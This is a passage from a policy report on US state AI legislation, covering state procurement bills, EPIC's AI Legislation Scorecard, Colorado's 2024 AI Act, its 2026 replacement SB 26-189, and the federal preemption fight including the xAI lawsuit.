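| California AB 13 | Inventory of high-risk state systems | Passed the Assembly, died in the Senate |
| California AB 302 | Inventory of high-risk state systems | Became law in October 2023 |
| Washington SB 5116 | Rules for buying and using automated systems | Introduced in 2021, did not pass |
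| Washington SB 5356 | Similar rules | Introduced in 2023, did not pass |
| Maryland SB 818 | Inventory, impact assessments and purchasing policies | Became law in 2024 |

Washington's bills came closest to Fergusson's proposals. They would have required agencies to prepare public accountability reports on automated systems and barred them from using systems that discriminate. Vermont and California chose only to inventory their agencies' systems. An inventory is useful because an agency can't oversee a system that nobody has listed. But listing California's unemployment fraud tool would not have prevented the state from freezing 600,000 legitimate claims.

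Besides requiring an inventory, Maryland's law directs the state's technology department to write policies on how agencies buy, use and assess high-risk AI. New systems must comply with these policies. Lawmakers left the details to the department, so the law's strictness depends on what the department writes.

### What state contracts say now

The best recent evidence suggests that contracts still contain few of the protections Fergusson wanted. In *How State Governments Should Purchase AI*, Kim and Kesari (2026) classified 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah. Of these provisions, 77% were boilerplate, 5.3% dealt with transparency, 3.0% with cybersecurity and 2.4% with fairness and accountability.

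Percentages of provisions are a slightly odd measure, because one strong testing clause could matter more than twenty weak ones. But 2.4% is only about 90 provisions. Even if each were in a different contract, more than half of the 215 contracts would have none.

Kim and Kesari also reanalyzed EPIC's data and found that more than four in five contracts came through NASPO's cooperative program and that the average contract lasted seven years. A bad clause can therefore spread to dozens of states and stay in force for years. Kim and Kesari put the median contract value at about $1 million, which is hard to reconcile with EPIC's published table, where most listed prices are far lower.

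Kim and Kesari disagree with Fergusson about the contract under which Deloitte is replacing MiDAS. Fergusson presents it as a step toward better audits, because Deloitte must deposit its source code with a third party that can check it at Michigan's request. Kim and Kesari found no meaningful requirement for bias testing or independent performance audits in either Michigan contract. Their point is more important, because access to the code doesn't oblige anyone to measure how many people the system wrongly accuses.

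The study's proposed remedies include standard contract clauses, closer review of high-risk purchases and a fact sheet from each vendor on its system's data, performance and limits. San José already uses such fact sheets for high-risk systems. States could adopt all of these remedies under their existing purchasing powers, so a list of bills like EPIC's would not show these changes. Cooperative purchasing could even help, because every state that buys through a lead state's agreement could get the better terms in it.

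## Comprehensive AI bills, EPIC's scorecard and the Colorado AI Act

EPIC's 2022 and 2023 lists showed which bills states had proposed and passed, but did not rate them. In June 2024, EPIC published the AI Legislation Scorecard, a rubric for rating such bills. About five weeks earlier, Colorado's governor had signed the first comprehensive state AI law, which would have met some of the scorecard's criteria but not others. Colorado replaced that law in May 2026, before it took effect.

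### What the scorecard asks for

Kara Williams wrote the scorecard, and Fergusson was one of its contributors. Williams drew on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and a model bill from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. The scorecard has ten criteria, designed mainly for comprehensive bills:

| Criterion | Main requirements |
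|---|---|
| Definitions | Cover simple algorithms as well as advanced AI, count discriminatory effects as discrimination, and avoid broad exemptions for government |
| Baseline requirements | Cover AI that contributes to an important decision even if it isn't the main factor; label AI-generated content; get creators' consent and pay them before training on their work, unless fair use applies |
| Algorithmic discrimination | Ban it outright |
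| Harmful uses | Ban at least emotion recognition, social scoring, nonconsensual deepfakes, and facial recognition that searches for a match among many people |
| Data minimization | Limit personal data to what a specific product needs, require consent, and delete training data within two years |
| Transparency and accountability | Require testing before use, yearly impact assessments and independent audits, public summaries, and a pause if a system shows bias |
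| Data security | Protect personal data and report breaches |
| Unfair practices | Ban manipulative design and retaliation against consumers or whistleblowers |
| Individual rights | Provide notice, an explanation, correction of errors, human review and an opt-out |
| Enforcement and rulemaking | Let individuals sue, and give officials enough power and money to enforce the law |

The scorecard has no points, weights or grades. It marks two items as a "bonus": a definition that also covers risks to things like elections and critical infrastructure, and extra damages for intentional or repeated violations. EPIC (2024) offered to grade bills on request, but without a formula two people could easily grade the same bill differently.

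Williams calls these minimum standards, but some are very demanding. One would bar companies from making important decisions with any system they can't explain, which could rule out many neural networks, even ones that make fewer mistakes than a simpler tool. The two-year limit on training data would also make the annual audits harder, because they must examine the quality of that data. Once a developer had deleted it, an auditor could check only the developer's records.

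### What Colorado passed in 2024

Senator Robert Rodriguez sponsored Colorado's SB 24-205 and worked closely on the text with Connecticut Senator James Maroney, according to EPIC's *Colorado is first state to pass broad AI legislation* (2024). The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* reported that the House passed the bill 41-22 and the Senate passed it 28-7. Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 17, and it was set to take effect on February 1, 2026.

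Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered AI that makes, or is a "substantial factor" in making, decisions that significantly affect a person's access to education, employment, financial services, essential government services, healthcare, housing, insurance or legal services, or the cost or terms of these. Suppose a Denver retailer with 500 employees bought software that ranks job applicants, and interviewed only those near the top. The law would have covered the software because its ranking was used in choosing whom to interview and could change the outcome.

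The software's developer would have had to take reasonable care to protect applicants from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. It would also have had to give the retailer a summary of the training data, the software's known limits, a description of how it had tested for bias, and instructions for monitoring. If the developer learned that the software had probably caused discrimination, it would have had 90 days to tell the attorney general and its other customers.

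The retailer would have owed applicants reasonable care too. It would have had to run a risk management program and complete an impact assessment, then repeat the assessment every year and within 90 days of a substantial change to the software. It would also have had to tell applicants about the software before making a decision. Anyone it rejected would have received the main reasons, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal, with human review if technically feasible. Deployers with fewer than 50 employees could have skipped the program and the assessment if they met certain conditions, such as not training the system on their own data.

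Only the attorney general could enforce the law. Courts would presume that a company had taken reasonable care if it followed the required procedures, though the attorney general could try to prove otherwise. A company would also have a defense if it found and fixed a violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and otherwise followed a recognized risk framework such as NIST's.

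### How the 2024 law measures up

EPIC praised some parts of the law and criticized others, but doesn't appear to have published a score for it. This report's own comparison applies four of the scorecard's criteria to the 2024 text.

The law did fairly well on definitions. It counted discriminatory effects and applied to tools that merely assisted a decision. But it defined AI as a system that "infers" how to produce its outputs, which might leave out simple rule-based programs that should be covered by the scorecard's standards. It failed the criterion on algorithmic discrimination because it imposed a duty of care, which the scorecard explicitly does not accept as a substitute for a ban.

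The Colorado AI Act partly met the criterion on transparency and accountability in EPIC's scorecard. It required yearly impact assessments, but companies could do their own, and the attorney general would see an assessment only on request. The scorecard calls for independent auditors and automatic reporting. On enforcement, the law let the attorney general write rules, and its defense for companies that fix their own violations was close to what the scorecard allows. It had no private right of action, which the scorecard treats as essential.

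### The dispute over results and intent

Governor Polis signed the law but asked legislators to reconsider its central idea. In a letter quoted by JD Supra, a legal publishing site, he wrote that discrimination laws generally focus on intentional conduct, whereas this one was "regulating the results of AI system use, regardless of intent".

That overstates how unusual the law was. Federal employment law has barred some practices with discriminatory effects, whatever the employer intended, since the Supreme Court decided *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971. Colorado's definition also covered only "unlawful" treatment or effects, and a company that had taken reasonable care would not have breached its duty just because its tool turned out to be biased. The law was new in requiring developers to look for such effects in advance, even though they may never use their own software to hire anyone or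 approve a loan.

Industry objected mostly to the law's cost and scope. A week after the signing, a coalition of trade groups wrote in AFSA's *SB24-205 Industry Letter to Gov. Jared Polis* (2024) that lawmakers had not addressed most of their concerns and that the law would harm large and small businesses. Fortune (2024) reported that small Colorado AI companies thought the largest developers might manage the requirements but startups could not, and that they proposed strengthening existing discrimination laws instead.

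The startups had a point, because the exemption for small companies applied only to deployers. A ten-person firm selling a hiring tool would still have had all of a developer's duties. It is much less clear how much those duties would have cost.

EPIC wanted a stricter law. Its *Advocacy groups call on Colorado lawmakers to strengthen the state's AI Act* (2024) reports that EPIC and 12 other organizations asked legislators to keep the broad definition of covered systems and the right to appeal to a person. They also asked for a private right of action and a complete ban on algorithmic discrimination. The choice between a ban and a duty of care matters most when a careful company's tool still discriminates. A ban protects the applicant better but leaves the company less certain how to comply.

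Provisions that let people sue are harder to pass. Businesses typically oppose them, as StateScoop's *New AI scorecard can assess strength of state, federal legislation* noted. The argument for them is that an attorney general's office can pursue only so many violations. Colorado's budget supports that argument. When legislators replaced the Colorado AI Act in 2026, they gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee.

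### How Colorado replaced the law

Legislators tried and failed to amend the law in their regular 2025 session, and Polis called a special session that August partly to try again. Rodriguez proposed cutting the law down to a few individual rights: to know about the system, get an explanation, and see and correct personal data. EPIC (2025) said a competing bill merely repeated existing law. Williams testified for the Rodriguez bill, and EPIC's Calli Schroeder testified against the competing one. EPIC therefore backed a bill that dropped much of the minimum in its own scorecard, presumably because it feared losing everything.

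Legislators agreed only on a delay, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The new start date was June 30, 2026. CAID's *State Spotlight* (2026), based on a tracker of state AI bills, seems mistaken in describing the special session's law as also requiring disclosures and impact assessments.

In October 2025, Polis convened a working group that included consumer groups, hospitals, school districts and technology companies. CAID reports that on March 17, 2026, the group released a replacement that all its members supported. On April 9, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the 2024 law, and the Justice Department moved to join the case two weeks later. Scace (2026) reported in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on April 27. Attorney General Phil Weiser also confirmed that he would not enforce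 the 2024 law that summer, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14. The working group had released its draft three weeks before xAI sued, so the lawsuit didn't start the rewrite, though it may have led legislators to act faster.

Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) removes most of the duties to prevent discrimination and keeps most of the rights to information:

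| Feature | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Technology covered | AI that infers how to produce outputs | Most software that uses personal data to guide decisions |
| Required influence | Could change the decision | Affects the decision and is more than a trivial factor |
| Duty of care against discrimination | Yes | No |
| Risk program and yearly assessment | Yes | No |
| Notice before a decision | Yes | Yes |
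| Explanation after a bad outcome | Yes | Yes, within 30 days |
| Human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general, usually after 60 days to fix the violation |

By the scorecard's standards, this is a weaker law overall. In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), EPIC objected to the loss of the testing and safety duties and to the many exempt industries. The law no longer covers legal services, and it gives healthcare companies and insurers broad exemptions. It covers decisions on public benefits but excludes fraud prevention. Depending on how courts read that exclusion, it could leave out tools like Fraud Detect, the software in Fergusson's procurement study.

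But the new law is better than the old one in some ways. Its definition includes simpler software, as the scorecard recommends. It also requires human reviewers to have training and the authority to overturn the decision, to look at the underlying evidence, and not to simply default to the system's output. Another useful section, which EPIC's summary leaves out, divides liability under Colorado's existing discrimination laws between developers and deployers according to fault, and generally prevents either from using a contract to make the other pay for its own discrimination.

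The remaining argument is over the rules that will implement the law. The state published a first draft in August 2026 and held a hearing on October 26, and it must adopt final rules by January 1, 2027, the day the law takes effect. The US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least 12 months to comply after the final rules come out, and complained that the state had published no quantitative estimate of the costs (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*).

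Weiser's office offered only to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw replied, fairly, that such a promise doesn't bind anyone later. EPIC called the draft a positive step, but Williams testified that many of the rules would still let deployers avoid responsibility for harm.

### Similar bills in other states

Connecticut's SB 2 closely resembled Colorado's 2024 law. It passed the state Senate that year but died in the House after Governor Ned Lamont threatened a veto. Connecticut has since passed a different measure, the CART Act, whose first duties took effect on October 1, 2026. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that one of these duties requires employers to disclose in mass layoff notices whether AI was involved. Virginia's legislature passed HB 2094, a bill on high-risk AI, in early 2025, but Governor Glenn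 Youngkin vetoed it that March.

In California, AB 331 stalled in 2023. Its successor, AB 2930, was still pending when Colorado acted, as the law firm TMCA noted, and failed when the 2024 session ended. California instead wrote regulations on automated decisions under its existing privacy law, which also take effect on January 1, 2027.

Neither California's rules nor Colorado's are clearly stricter. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that California's regulations apply only when software replaces human judgment, whereas Colorado's law also covers tools that assist a person. California also exempts many smaller businesses, while Colorado has no size limit. But California generally requires companies to offer either an opt-out or an appeal to someone who can overturn the decision. Colorado's act has no opt-out of its own and requires human review only where commercially reasonable.

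The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a Washington think tank, found a broader shift in 2025 from comprehensive bills to narrower laws, often focused on transparency. Colorado's replacement law fits that pattern, and FPF notes that the law includes several of the working group's recommendations. Narrow laws can still be strict, as some of the chatbot laws are. But if a state regulates one use at a time, biased hiring or lending tools may be covered only by older discrimination laws.

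### Federal preemption

Polis had wanted national rules from the start. In his 2024 signing letter, he called for the federal government to "limit and preempt varied compliance burdens", Denver7 reported, and in 2025 he supported the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. EPIC opposed the ban, as did 40 attorneys general, including Weiser, and hundreds of state legislators. The Senate voted 99-1 to drop it, and the later attempt to pass it through the defense bill also failed.

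EPIC supports federal AI legislation. Its scorecard requires only that a federal law leave more protective state rules in place, so Congress would set a minimum and states could go further. That would not give companies the single set of rules they want. The ten-year ban would have spared them many of the differences between state rules, but it offered the public no federal protections in exchange.

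In his December 2025 executive order, which EPIC also opposed, President Trump turned to the courts instead. The xAI case was the first in which the Justice Department joined a challenge to a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department argued that Colorado violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by forcing companies to prevent unintentional differences between groups while permitting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. The law's definition of discrimination did exclude using AI to widen an applicant pool for that purpose. xAI also argued that the law compelled speech and interfered with interstate commerce.

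These arguments depend on the Constitution and are not preemption arguments in the strict sense, since Congress has passed no general AI law that could override Colorado's. A win for xAI could still have threatened similar rules elsewhere, such as Illinois's ban on employers using AI in ways that have discriminatory effects.

Colorado's replacement removed many of the provisions at issue, and EPIC thought this might make some or all of the claims moot. Mills described the case as ongoing in October 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that the case could delay the new law, but in late November Zweifel-Keegan still gave January 1 as the start date. The administration has also issued a national legislative framework, which the law firm Barnes & Thornburg dates to March 2026, but it has no force unless Congress enacts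 it.
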